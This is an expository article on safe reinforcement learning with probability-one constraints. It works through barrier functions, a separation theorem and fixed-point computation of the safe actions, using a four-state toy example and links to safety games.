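# Whether safe policies can be learned separately from optimal ones when safety must hold with probability one

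## Safe policies, optimal policies and constraints that hold with probability one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a restriction, usually because some outcomes, such as a collision or an overdose, are too harmful for any reward to offset. The strictest of several versions requires the agent to avoid those outcomes with probability one. The agent must then learn which behaviour is safe and which safe behaviour earns the most reward. Much recent theory concerns whether it can learn what is safe first, independently of learning what is most rewarding.

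### The model

Theorists usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities

$$P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Since a run may go on for ever, later rewards count for less. The discounted return of a run is

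$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1},$$

with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the value function is the average return from a given starting state under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid S_0=s\,\right].$$

The Bellman equation makes values computable by writing the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. For the best achievable value $V^*$, with $r(s,a)$ as the average immediate reward, it reads

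$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give the standard result that a single policy attains $V^*$ from every state. This policy takes a maximising action in each state, so it needs no memory or randomness.

A toy problem with four states, the two-route example, is enough to show most of the difficulties.

| State | Action | What happens |
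|---|---|---|
| A | left | moves to B |
| A | right | moves to C |
| A | shortcut | ends with reward 1 (probability 0.9) or moves to D (0.1) |
| B | fast | ends with reward 10 (0.99) or with damage and no reward (0.01) |
| B | slow | ends with reward 2 |
| C | only action | ends with reward 5 |
| D | only action | ends with damage and no reward |

Moves between states carry no reward, nothing happens after a run ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. We can find the value of each state by working backwards with the Bellman equation. At B, "fast" is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and "slow" is worth 2, so B is worth 9.9. C is worth 5 and D is worth 0. At A, "left" is worth 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91, "right" is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "shortcut" is worth 0.9. The optimal policy therefore goes left and then fast, and one run in a hundred ends in damage.

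### Adding the damage

That calculation treated damage as nothing worse than a missed reward. To rule it out, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, put a second signal next to the reward. After each step the agent observes a damage signal $D_{t+1}$, which equals 1 if an unsafe event occurred and 0 otherwise. In the strictest case the agent must then solve

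$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}D_{t+1}=0\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big)=1.$$

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) had already argued that reinforcement learning needs such a signal besides the reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) poses the same kind of problem with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter, and describes this avoidance as "categorical".

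In the two-route example, the constraint excludes both "fast" and "shortcut". Taking the shortcut does no immediate damage, but it can lead to D, where the only action does damage. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on everything that may follow it. A state and action form an unsafe pair if every later policy leaves a positive probability of damage, and the safe set contains all states from which some policy avoids damage for ever with probability one. Here the unsafe pairs are "shortcut" at A, "fast" at B and the single action at D, and the safe set is A, B and C.

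Terms vary between authors. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses "safe set" for the states that currently satisfy the constraints, which would include D, and "feasible set" for the states from which a given policy keeps satisfying them.

Once the unsafe pairs are removed, "left" can lead only to "slow" and is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best safe policy therefore goes right and earns 4.5. Requiring safety with probability one reduces the return by 4.41, about half of what the unconstrained agent would earn.

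### Four strengths of requirement

Most work on safe reinforcement learning asks for less than this. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations and the relations between them. Write $N$ for the total number of damaging events in a run. An expected-cost constraint limits its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]\le d.$$

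Wachi and colleagues count this constraint among the most popular choices, because it has the same form as the value function and many of the usual methods still apply. Oh and colleagues object that it still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. In the two-route example, a limit of $d=0.05$ allows "left, then fast", since its expected damage is only 0.01. Even with a limit of 0.005, the agent can still use that route some of the time. It can toss a fair coin at A, go left and fast on heads and right on tails, and earn 6.705 on average while meeting the limit exactly.

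A high-probability requirement (control theorists say "joint chance constraint") bounds the chance that anything goes wrong at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N\ge 1)\le\delta.$$

Because $N$ is a whole number, $\mathbb{P}(N\ge1)$ cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[N]$. An expected-cost limit of $\delta$ therefore guarantees the high-probability requirement, though it is stricter than necessary when one run can contain several damaging events. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to humanoid and aerial robots. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. If the expected total is at most zero, the chance of any violation is at most $\delta$. This implication is exact without discounting, but the converse does not hold.

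An almost-sure constraint is the one in the problem above:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N=0)=1.$$

A sure requirement drops probability altogether and looks at each trajectory $\tau$ separately:

$$N(\tau)=0\ \text{ for every trajectory } \tau \text{ that is possible under } \pi.$$

In general, an event can be almost sure, meaning it has probability one, without being sure. A fair coin will almost surely land heads eventually, but it could in principle land tails forever. For avoiding damage in a finite MDP, however, sure and almost-sure safety are equivalent. Any damage in a run occurs after finitely many steps, and the probability of those steps is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives this argument. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) reports that if policies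 can bring the probability of avoiding damage arbitrarily close to one, then some policy reaches one exactly. With continuous randomness, sure and almost-sure safety are no longer equivalent, since an exact wind speed may be possible and still have probability zero.

The almost-sure constraint is also an expected-cost constraint with $d=0$. Because $N$ cannot be negative, its average is zero only if $N=0$ with probability one. Castellano and colleagues write out this equivalence, and Oh and colleagues describe their own problem as a limiting case of the expected-cost problem.

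One reason for a separate theory is algorithmic. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that the usual expected-cost methods typically reach feasibility only asymptotically, with a possibly unbounded number of violations during training. The two-route example illustrates another. Under a limit of 0.005, "fast" can't be classified as safe or unsafe on its own, because how often the agent may take it at B depends on how often the agent goes to B, and the best way to use the allowance depends on the rewards. Under a limit of zero there is no allowance to use, so each state-action pair is either permitted or ruled out.

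### What an engineer would gain

If the answer to the safety question does not depend on the rewards, an engineer can work it out once and reuse it when the task changes. For example, a warehouse robot may fetch boxes this month and count stock the next, among the same shelves and with the same motors. In the two-route example, reducing the reward at C from 5 to 1 changes the best safe policy, because "left, then slow" now has a value of 1.8 and "right" has a value of 0.9, but the list of unsafe pairs is unchanged.

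A common alternative is to fold safety into the reward as a penalty. With a penalty of $c$ for damage, "left, then fast" is worth $8.91-0.009c$, so the penalty deters the agent only if $c$ exceeds 490. If the reward for "fast" rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises to 9,400. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to know the rewards and set it again for the next task. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes this approach among the soft constraints, which usually lead to a safer policy but carry no formal guarantee.

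Learning safety separately may also make the search for reward easier, since Castellano and colleagues note that it can run over a smaller set once the unsafe states and actions are known. Some robotics work already separates the two. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy and a safety filter in separate modules, with no safety term in the task reward. The filter replaces unsafe actions before the robot executes them. However, the paper's equivalence result assumes a perfect filter, and the learned filter only approximates one, so the result does not cover the controller deployed on the robot.

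### Three questions

Whether safety can be solved separately is really three questions, and a yes to one is compatible with a no to the next.

If the MDP is known and nothing has to be learned, can the safe actions be defined and computed without the rewards? The constraint contains no reward term, which suggests that they can. Castellano and colleagues proved in *Assured RL* that a barrier function, equal to 0 for safe state-action pairs and minus infinity for unsafe ones, can encode the safety information by itself.

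A learner that does not know the transition probabilities may be able to find the safe actions before it finds the best policy, and from less data. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, proposed learning safe actions "separately and more efficiently". The intuition is that safety is a yes-or-no matter. When the constraint tolerates no damage, a single damaging event shows that "fast" is unsafe, whereas a learner needs many samples to tell an average reward of 4.5 from one of 4.6. However, the damaging event has to occur first, which takes a hundred tries on average if it happens at a rate of one in a hundred.

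Can the learner do all this without causing damage on the way? For one that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings the answer is no, and Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their model-free setting, meaning one where the learner has no model of the transitions. Methods that do avoid damage bring in knowledge from somewhere else:

- Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant dynamics, and say that provably safe learning does not apply where no such model exists.
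- Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect safety filter exists before training begins.
- *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) starts from a behaviour policy that already keeps to safe states, which engineers either craft by hand or build from recorded data. Even then the method allows a small probability of unsafe visits in practice.

### What "probability one" describes

"Probability one" refers to different things in different theorems. In the constrained problem above, the agent's final policy must avoid damage with probability one. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* studies a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among slot machines with no states to move between, and shows that a learner that keeps trying will eventually identify every unsafe machine with probability one. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the constraint must hold with probability one during training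 as well as for the final policy.

A guarantee of one kind does not imply the others. A learner that keeps trying "fast" at B will, with probability one, eventually detect that the pair is unsafe, but only by causing damage. Eventual detection also does not certify a policy at any fixed time. The chance of a hundred clean trials is $0.99^{100}$, about 37 per cent, and a learner that stopped there could put "fast" into service. Castellano and colleagues therefore attach a confidence level of $1-\delta$, rather than certainty, to the number of samples that is enough to find all the unsafe pairs. An agent that always goes right never causes damage, during training or afterwards, but it also never learns anything about "fast".

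The bandit paper also shows that unsafe machines can be detected with probability one even when safety is required only with some lower probability. In this relaxed case, Castellano and colleagues let the designer set a threshold below one for the probability of a safe outcome. Their test discards every machine at or below the threshold with probability one, but it also discards a limited share of the safe machines, and a machine that survives may still fail occasionally.

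## Computing the safe actions without the rewards

An engineer who knows an MDP in full, including which transitions cause damage, can calculate the safe actions. Castellano and colleagues derive this calculation indirectly, by first including safety in the reward and then separating it into its own function.

### Putting the damage into the return

The logarithm $\log(1-D_{t+1})$ is 0 after a harmless step and $-\infty$ after a damaging one. Castellano and colleagues add it to the reward at every step, which gives each policy a new value:

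$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}+\log(1-D_{t+1})\big)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big].$$

The logarithm carries no discount. A discount would change nothing, because any positive fraction of $-\infty$ is still $-\infty$.

Maximising $\tilde V$ is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. A policy that breaks the constraint causes damage with positive probability at some step. That step alone makes its average $-\infty$, however large its finite rewards are. If a policy has a finite value, damage therefore has probability zero at every step. A run has only countably many steps, so the probability of damage ever occurring is also zero, and the policy meets the constraint. Its logarithms are then all 0 with probability one, so its new value equals its old one. The policies with a finite value are therefore exactly the safe ones, and their ranking stays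 the same.

In the two-route example, "left, then fast" drops from 8.91 to $-\infty$ and "shortcut" from 0.9 to $-\infty$. "Right" stays at 4.5, and "left, then slow" stays at 1.8. Every policy is worth $-\infty$ at D, where the constrained problem has no solution.

With an infinite penalty for damage, a damaging transition that has probability zero under a policy contributes zero times infinity to the average. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues avoid this by assigning damage a finite penalty $\lambda$, taking the average, and only then letting $\lambda$ grow without limit. The transition contributes $0\times\lambda=0$ for every $\lambda$, and so nothing in the limit. Letting $\lambda$ grow also removes the need to choose a new penalty for each task, since an infinite penalty is above every threshold.

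### The separation theorem

To get safety back out, Castellano and colleagues keep the logarithms and drop the rewards. The result is the barrier function of a policy:

$$B^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\log(1-D_{t+1})\,\Big|\,S_0=s,\,A_0=a\Big].$$

It equals 0 if an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$ will, with probability one, never cause damage. Otherwise it equals $-\infty$, even if the probability of damage is only one in a million.

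Now let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average of the full return, rewards and logarithms together, from the same starting pair. The separation theorem applies to every policy $\pi$, provided that the rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+B^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The same $Q$ appears on both sides of the equation. The proof has two cases. If $\pi$ is safe from $(s,a)$, then $B^{\pi}(s,a)=0$ and adding it changes nothing. If $\pi$ is unsafe from $(s,a)$, then $B^{\pi}(s,a)=-\infty$. The rewards can add only a finite amount, so $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=-\infty$ as well, and the equation becomes $-\infty=-\infty-\infty$.

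The two assumptions keep the reward part finite. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the discounted total lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Without a discount, a run that earns 1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, and if there were also a chance of damage, the sum would be $\infty-\infty$, which is undefined. For undiscounted problems, Castellano and colleagues assume instead that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

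### How much the theorem proves

The theorem's equation is nearly a tautology, because $Q$ already contains the minus infinities and adding them again has no effect. The function that is 0 everywhere satisfies the same equation, and it contains no information about safety. But the proof also establishes that, for any bounded rewards, $Q^{\pi}$ is $-\infty$ exactly where $B^{\pi}$ is.

The same argument gives a more informative identity. Let $J^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average discounted reward alone, with damage ignored. Then

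$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=J^{\pi}(s,a)+B^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $J^{\pi}$ does not involve the damage signal and $B^{\pi}$ does not involve the rewards. Even this holds only for one policy at a time. The best $J$ plus the best $B$ is generally not the best $Q$, which is why masking the unsafe actions in an unconstrained solution fails.

Safety can also be assessed without rewards when constraints need not hold with probability one. The smallest achievable probability of damage is 0.01 after "fast", 0.1 after "shortcut" and 1 at D, and none of these values depends on rewards. The case for separation therefore rests on the best barrier function having its own Bellman equation, and on that one function describing every safe policy.

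### A Bellman equation with no rewards in it

The best barrier function is

$$B^{*}(s,a)=\max_{\pi}B^{\pi}(s,a).$$

$B^*(s,a)$ is 0 if at least one policy avoids damage after the pair $(s,a)$, and $-\infty$ if none does, so it is $-\infty$ at exactly the unsafe pairs. Taking the maximum over policies matters because, as Castellano and colleagues point out, the barrier function of a poor policy can be $-\infty$ at many pairs where $B^*$ is 0. For example, a policy that takes "fast" at B has $B^{\pi}(\text{A, left})=-\infty$, but $B^{*}(\text{A, left})=0$ because the agent could still choose "slow" after going left.

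Castellano and colleagues show that $B^*$ satisfies

$$B^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}B^{*}(S_{t+1},a')\,\Big|\,S_t=s,\,A_t=a\Big].$$

They derive this from a standard theorem about minimising non-negative costs, with $-\log(1-D_{t+1})$ as the cost. In a finite MDP it reduces to simple logic. An average of quantities that are each 0 or $-\infty$ is 0 only if every possible outcome is 0, and a maximum is 0 if at least one action gives 0. The equation therefore amounts to this rule:

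> A pair is safe if none of its possible transitions causes damage and every possible next state has at least one safe action.

The rule holds in both directions. If a pair is safe, some policy avoids damage after it, so the first transition cannot cause damage and the rest of that policy avoids damage from whichever state comes next. Conversely, if the two conditions hold, the agent can take the action, observe the next state, and follow a damage-free policy from there.

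The equation does not need the logarithm. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) write 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and read the equation as a logical "or". A state-action pair is unsafe if the present state is already a failure or if an unsafe state follows.

Formal verification has long used the same rule for safety games, in which a controller plays against an opponent and loses if play ever enters a bad state. The opponent's moves replace chance, so the rule depends on which transitions are possible but not on how probable they are. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) applies a version of the rule to controllers that cannot see the whole state. In this version, which does not use rewards, a controller's memory qualifies if it is safe now and there is some action after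 which every possible observation permits a move to another qualifying memory.

### Every safe policy as a list of forbidden actions

Once $B^*$ is available, Castellano and colleagues describe the safe policies as

$$\Pi_{\text{safe}}=\{\pi:\ \pi(a\mid s)=0\ \text{ whenever }\ B^{*}(s,a)=-\infty\}.$$

To be safe, a policy must avoid the forbidden actions, but it may choose among the others with any probabilities. This is enough because a permitted action taken in a safe state causes no damage and leads to a state that also has a permitted action, so the agent can repeat the step indefinitely. Conversely, a policy that takes a forbidden action in some safe state, even occasionally, has a positive probability of damage when it starts from that state.

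As written, however, the formula makes $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ empty in any MDP that contains a state with no safe action. D is such a state. Its only action is forbidden, so a policy would have to give that action probability 0, but the probabilities of the actions at D must add up to 1. Applying the list only inside the safe set fixes this. Oh and colleagues do so when they define their admissible policies, and Castellano and colleagues use the same restriction in their 2024 work.

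Even the repaired formula describes only the policies that are safe from *every* safe state, which is slightly stricter than necessary for an agent with one fixed starting point. For example, a policy that goes right at A and would go fast at B never visits B when it starts from A. It never causes damage, although going fast at B is not on the list. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) allows for this by requiring a winning strategy to keep to the permitted moves only at positions it can reach.

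The game literature calls the full list of permitted moves the most permissive or maximally permissive strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports the classical result that this strategy, where it exists, is unique, needs no memory, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. In an MDP where a state-action pair can lead to many states, the time is instead proportional to the number of possible transitions.

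Under an almost-sure constraint, an agent can mix safe actions in any proportion. But no list of allowed actions can express the expected-damage limit of 0.005, because a list that permits the coin-toss policy also permits going left and fast every time.

A list would not work for every requirement that must hold with probability one, either. Suppose a robot must eventually reach its charging station. It can always wait one more step, but it must not wait forever, and a list that permits "wait" in a given state permits both. A requirement to avoid damage is easier to express as a list because any failure happens at a specific step, through a specific action.

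### Why the equation has several solutions

The ordinary Bellman equation has a single solution because of the discount. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, whereas two solutions would stay the same distance apart. The barrier equation has no discount, and the gap between 0 and $-\infty$ would not shrink if it had one. It can therefore have several solutions. Labeling every state-action pair unsafe is one of them, because if every action in every next state is unsafe, the equation makes every current pair unsafe too.

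In the two-route example, the trouble comes from what happens after a run ends. To fit the equation, the end has to be a state as well. Call it E, and give it a single action that returns to E without damage. The equation at E is then

$$B(\text{E})=0+B(\text{E}),$$

and both 0 and $-\infty$ satisfy it. Choosing 0 leads to the correct labels everywhere else. Choosing $-\infty$ makes "slow" unsafe, since it leads to E, and C's action unsafe for the same reason. Both routes from A then become unsafe, and so does everything else.

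Setting $B(\text{E})=0$ by definition removes the false solution here, but that does not help when the agent keeps running. Suppose C were a dock where the robot stays forever. C would then also have a loop whose label the equation does not determine, and the example would have four solutions. In one of them, C is wrongly labelled unsafe, while B, D and E are labelled correctly. A robot that followed those labels would never cause damage, but it would needlessly avoid the route through C.

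A solution of the barrier equation may label some safe pairs unsafe, but every pair it labels safe is safe. Such a pair cannot cause damage, and every possible next state has a pair labelled safe, so the agent can keep choosing these pairs forever. *Minkowski games* (2016) uses this argument to show that the winning region of a safety game is the greatest fixed point, the largest set that the rule leaves unchanged. Likewise, $B^*$ is the largest solution of the barrier equation, the one that labels the most pairs safe.

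Control theory has the same result with the sign reversed. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) studies deterministic problems with non-negative costs and no discount, where the optimal cost is the smallest solution of Bellman's equation. A proof in *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses the corresponding property for stochastic problems. The equation in the 2015 work has extra solutions because adding a positive constant to any solution produces another. When costs can only be 0 or infinity, the constant must be infinite, and adding it makes every pair unsafe.

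### Iterating from "everything is safe"

To find the largest solution, one can start with the most optimistic guess and correct it. Set $B_0(s,a)=0$ for every pair, and then repeat

$$B_{k+1}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}B_k(S_{t+1},a')\,\Big|\,S_t=s,\,A_t=a\Big].$$

The first round finds the actions that can cause damage immediately. Later rounds find actions that can lead to a state whose actions are all unsafe. This is what happens in the two-route example, with E remaining at 0 throughout:

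| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, shortcut | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| B, fast | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| B, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, only action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, only action | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

Round one flags "fast" at B and the single action at D. D now has no safe actions, so round two flags "shortcut" at A, which can lead to D. B still has "slow", so "left" remains safe. Round three changes nothing, so the calculation ends without having used the rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1.

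In a finite MDP, this procedure always stops at $B^*$. There are finitely many labels, and they can change only from safe to unsafe, because a guess with more unsafe pairs never produces a result with fewer. After the first round, a round can flag a new pair only if the previous round left another state without safe actions. The number of rounds that change any label is therefore at most one more than the number of unsafe states, which is two in the example.

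The iteration also stops at the right solution, $B^*$. Every solution $B$ lies at or below the starting guess of 0. The rule preserves this order and leaves $B$ unchanged, so $B$ lies at or below $B_k$ in every round. Since $B^*$ is a solution, the iteration cannot fall below it. The iteration also cannot stop above $B^*$, because the labels at which it stops form a solution, and no solution labels an unsafe pair safe. If the iteration started with every pair labeled unsafe, the labels would never change.

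At round $k$, $B_k(s,a)=-\infty$ if every policy risks damage within $k$ steps of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The game literature builds the same sets. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) starts from the bad states, adds at stage $i$ the states from which the opponent can force a failure within $i$ steps, and takes the remaining states as the winning region. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* starts with all positions and removes the ones that fail until no more can be removed.

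The argument depends on finiteness. Suppose that in some state the agent must pick a whole number $n$ and then suffers damage after $n$ steps. Damage is certain, but after any finite number of rounds the larger numbers still look safe, so the procedure would never flag an action that leads to this state. *Minkowski games* therefore needs a finiteness assumption on the controller's moves to reach the winning region by repeating such steps. Continuous state spaces raise further problems.

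### The dependence runs one way

The calculation of $B^*$ uses only the possible transitions and the damage signal, so the result stays valid when the rewards change. Oh and colleagues say their safety filter can be reused in this way only if the transition probabilities and the set of failures stay the same. If either changes, the list can change a good deal. For example, if worn motors mean that "slow" at B can also cause damage, round one flags both actions at B, round two flags "left" at A, and "right" becomes the only safe action at A.

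Finding the optimal policy, however, does depend on knowing the safe actions. The value of going left from A is 8.91 if "fast" is available at B and 1.8 if it is not, so the agent cannot choose between left and right until it knows which actions are safe further on. Oh and colleagues describe the separation of safety from performance as "complete", but they also build the filter first, without reference to the task, and then train the task policy with the filter in place.

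*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) learns safety and performance together instead of computing the safe actions first. Its joint value function stops crediting further reward once the task value exceeds a separate safety value. This method needs no safety filter supplied beforehand. It also avoids the jerky behaviour that can result when a filter repeatedly overrides a policy that doesn't account for it. In tests on simulated control tasks, the trained policies had almost no safety violations.

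The drawback is that safety now depends on the rewards. Rao and colleagues compute the safety value of the policy they are currently learning, much like $B^{\pi}$, whereas the separate approach computes the best achievable safety, like $B^*$. The current policy is generally safe from only some of the states in the full safe set. They also rescale the safety margin to match the size of the task returns, because the method compares the two directly. Since the margin is finite and the method averages it over next states, good outcomes can in principle offset a rare failure, which is impossible when failure counts as $-\infty$.

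The coupling also makes convergence harder to prove. The safety equation has a single solution when the policy is fixed, and so does the joint equation when the safety values are fixed. But a small change in the joint values can abruptly switch the policy, which changes the safety values. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety values on a faster timescale than the joint values. A new task with different rewards would generally lead to a different policy, so the agent would have to learn the safety values again.

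## Why it matters which transitions are possible, not how likely they are

Calculating $B^*$ requires knowing only whether each transition probability is zero. In the two-route example, "fast" causes damage with probability 0.01, but the labels would be the same at 0.5 or one in a billion. The transitions with positive probability make up the support of the MDP, which alone determines the safe set in a finite MDP.

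### Why the support is enough

Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and support. The same transitions are possible in both, and the same ones cause damage, but their probabilities may differ. Fix any policy $\pi$, and let $h$ be a finite history: the states, actions and damage signals of the first $n$ steps. Its probability is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(h)=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1},d_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

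A product is positive exactly when all its factors are, so the same histories are possible in both MDPs. Any damage in a run occurs after finitely many steps, and there are countably many finite histories. Damage therefore has positive probability exactly when some possible history ends in it, so the policy is safe in both MDPs or in neither. This holds for every policy, so the two MDPs have the same safe set and the same unsafe pairs.

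This is the same argument that makes sure and almost-sure safety coincide in a finite MDP.

A finite MDP also has a gap in the achievable probabilities of avoiding damage. From any state, the best achievable probability is either exactly 1 or at most $1-\rho^{n}$, where $\rho$ is a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and $n$ is now the number of unsafe states. This is because every action in an unsafe state can either cause damage or lead to a state that the iteration for $B^*$ ruled out in an earlier round. Whatever the agent does from an unsafe state, it therefore causes damage within $n$ steps with probability at least $\rho^{n}$. *Revelations* (2024) proves a similar gap for agents that cannot see the whole state, although there the exponent can be exponential in the number of states.

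Other goals can also depend on how likely transitions are. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* gives an example in which someone has removed one card from a pack of 52. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it names the missing card. It only needs to learn which cards can appear. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it wins with probability one, but not surely, because some card might never come up. If someone has added a duplicate card instead, the agent has to estimate how often each card appears and guess that the most frequent one is the duplicate. However long it samples, it may be wrong.

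The same work considers an agent that must be safe in several candidate MDPs without knowing which one it is in. Until an observation rules out a candidate, the agent has to allow for every transition that is possible in any of them. Candidates with the same support count as one because they have the same possible transitions. In the two-route example, it makes no difference whether the engineer thinks "fast" fails once in a hundred times or once in three. But if "slow" can also cause damage in one candidate, and nothing at A can rule that candidate out, the agent has to go right.

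One drawback of ignoring the size of the probabilities is that the value of the best safe policy can jump when a probability reaches zero. Let $p$ be the probability that "fast" causes damage. As $p$ shrinks, the value of "left, then fast" rises towards 9, but the best almost surely safe policy is worth 4.5 for every positive $p$ and 9 only when $p$ is exactly zero. Another drawback is that the support is hard to establish from data, since no number of trials without damage rules out a small enough positive $p$.

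### The largest safe strategy

Removing the probabilities leaves a graph, to which the safety games of formal verification apply directly. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) say that one strategy subsumes another if it allows every play the other allows. They show that the most permissive winning strategy in a safety game subsumes every other winning strategy.

This strategy allows every move that stays inside the winning region. No winning strategy can allow any other move, because the opponent can force a loss from any position outside that region.

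Comparing plays also resolves the problem with the policy that goes right at A and would go fast at B. This policy is safe from A but breaks the list of forbidden actions. Its only play from A is the move to C, which the list allows. So the list excludes some safe policies but no safe behaviour. Bernet and colleagues also prove that essentially only safety games have a largest winning strategy, so other goals need other methods.

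An algorithm can compute $B^*$ in time proportional to the number of possible transitions by keeping a count of the remaining safe actions in each state. When a state's count reaches zero, the algorithm goes backwards along the transitions into that state, crosses off the actions that can lead there and lowers the counts accordingly. It follows each transition at most once. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives the matching result for games, where the forbidden moves are the controller's moves out of the winning region and can be found in time linear in the number of edges.

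### Why only a limit of zero splits into separate rules

For any constraint on damage alone, whether almost-sure or expected-cost, the set of acceptable policies does not depend on the rewards. The two kinds of constraint differ in the shape of that set.

Let $n_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that this step causes damage. The expected total damage is

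$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]=\sum_{s,a}n_\pi(s,a)\,q(s,a).$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A limit of zero therefore forbids each damaging action separately. If the limit is positive, the terms share it, and how much of it each term uses depends on the agent's choices in other states.

In the two-route example, let $x$ be the probability of going left at A, $z$ the probability of the shortcut, and $y$ the probability of going fast at B. A limit of 0.005 on expected damage means

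$$0.01\,xy+0.1\,z\le 0.005.$$

Without the shortcut, the condition is $xy\le\tfrac12$, so how often the agent may go fast at B depends on how often it goes left. If it goes left half the time, it may always go fast, but if it always goes left, it may go fast at most half the time. With a limit of zero, the condition becomes $z=0$ and $xy=0$. If $x=0$, the agent never reaches B, so it loses nothing by also setting $y=0$. The two separate rules $z=0$ and $y=0$ therefore allow every safe run.

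Rewards determine how the agent should use the allowance. The best policy goes left half the time, always choosing "fast" at B, and goes right the other half, for a value of 6.705. If the reward at C drops from 5 to 1, the best policy always goes left and chooses "fast" at B with probability ½, for a value of 5.355. The drop in reward changes the best probability of "fast" at B but not the set of acceptable policies.

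The starting state matters too. Under the same limit, an agent that starts at B may go fast only half the time, even with the original rewards. None of this happens with a limit of zero. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the zero-limit problem as an unconstrained MDP inside the safe set. It has a deterministic optimal policy that does not depend on the starting state.

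*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two actions in each of two states and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state. Three of the four combinations of actions are acceptable, and the fourth reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. Each action belongs to at least one acceptable combination, so a list that permits all those actions also permits the unacceptable combination.

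One could instead list the forbidden combinations of actions, but there can be far too many. Junges and colleagues construct a corridor of $n$ stages with the bad state at the end. At each stage, one action always leads onwards, and the other leads onwards half the time and otherwise makes the bad state unreachable. The probability of reaching the bad state may be at most $0.5^{n/2+1}$. Choosing the action that always leads onwards at any $n/2$ stages exceeds this limit, but choosing it at one fewer need not. With 20 stages, there are therefore 184,756 minimal forbidden combinations.

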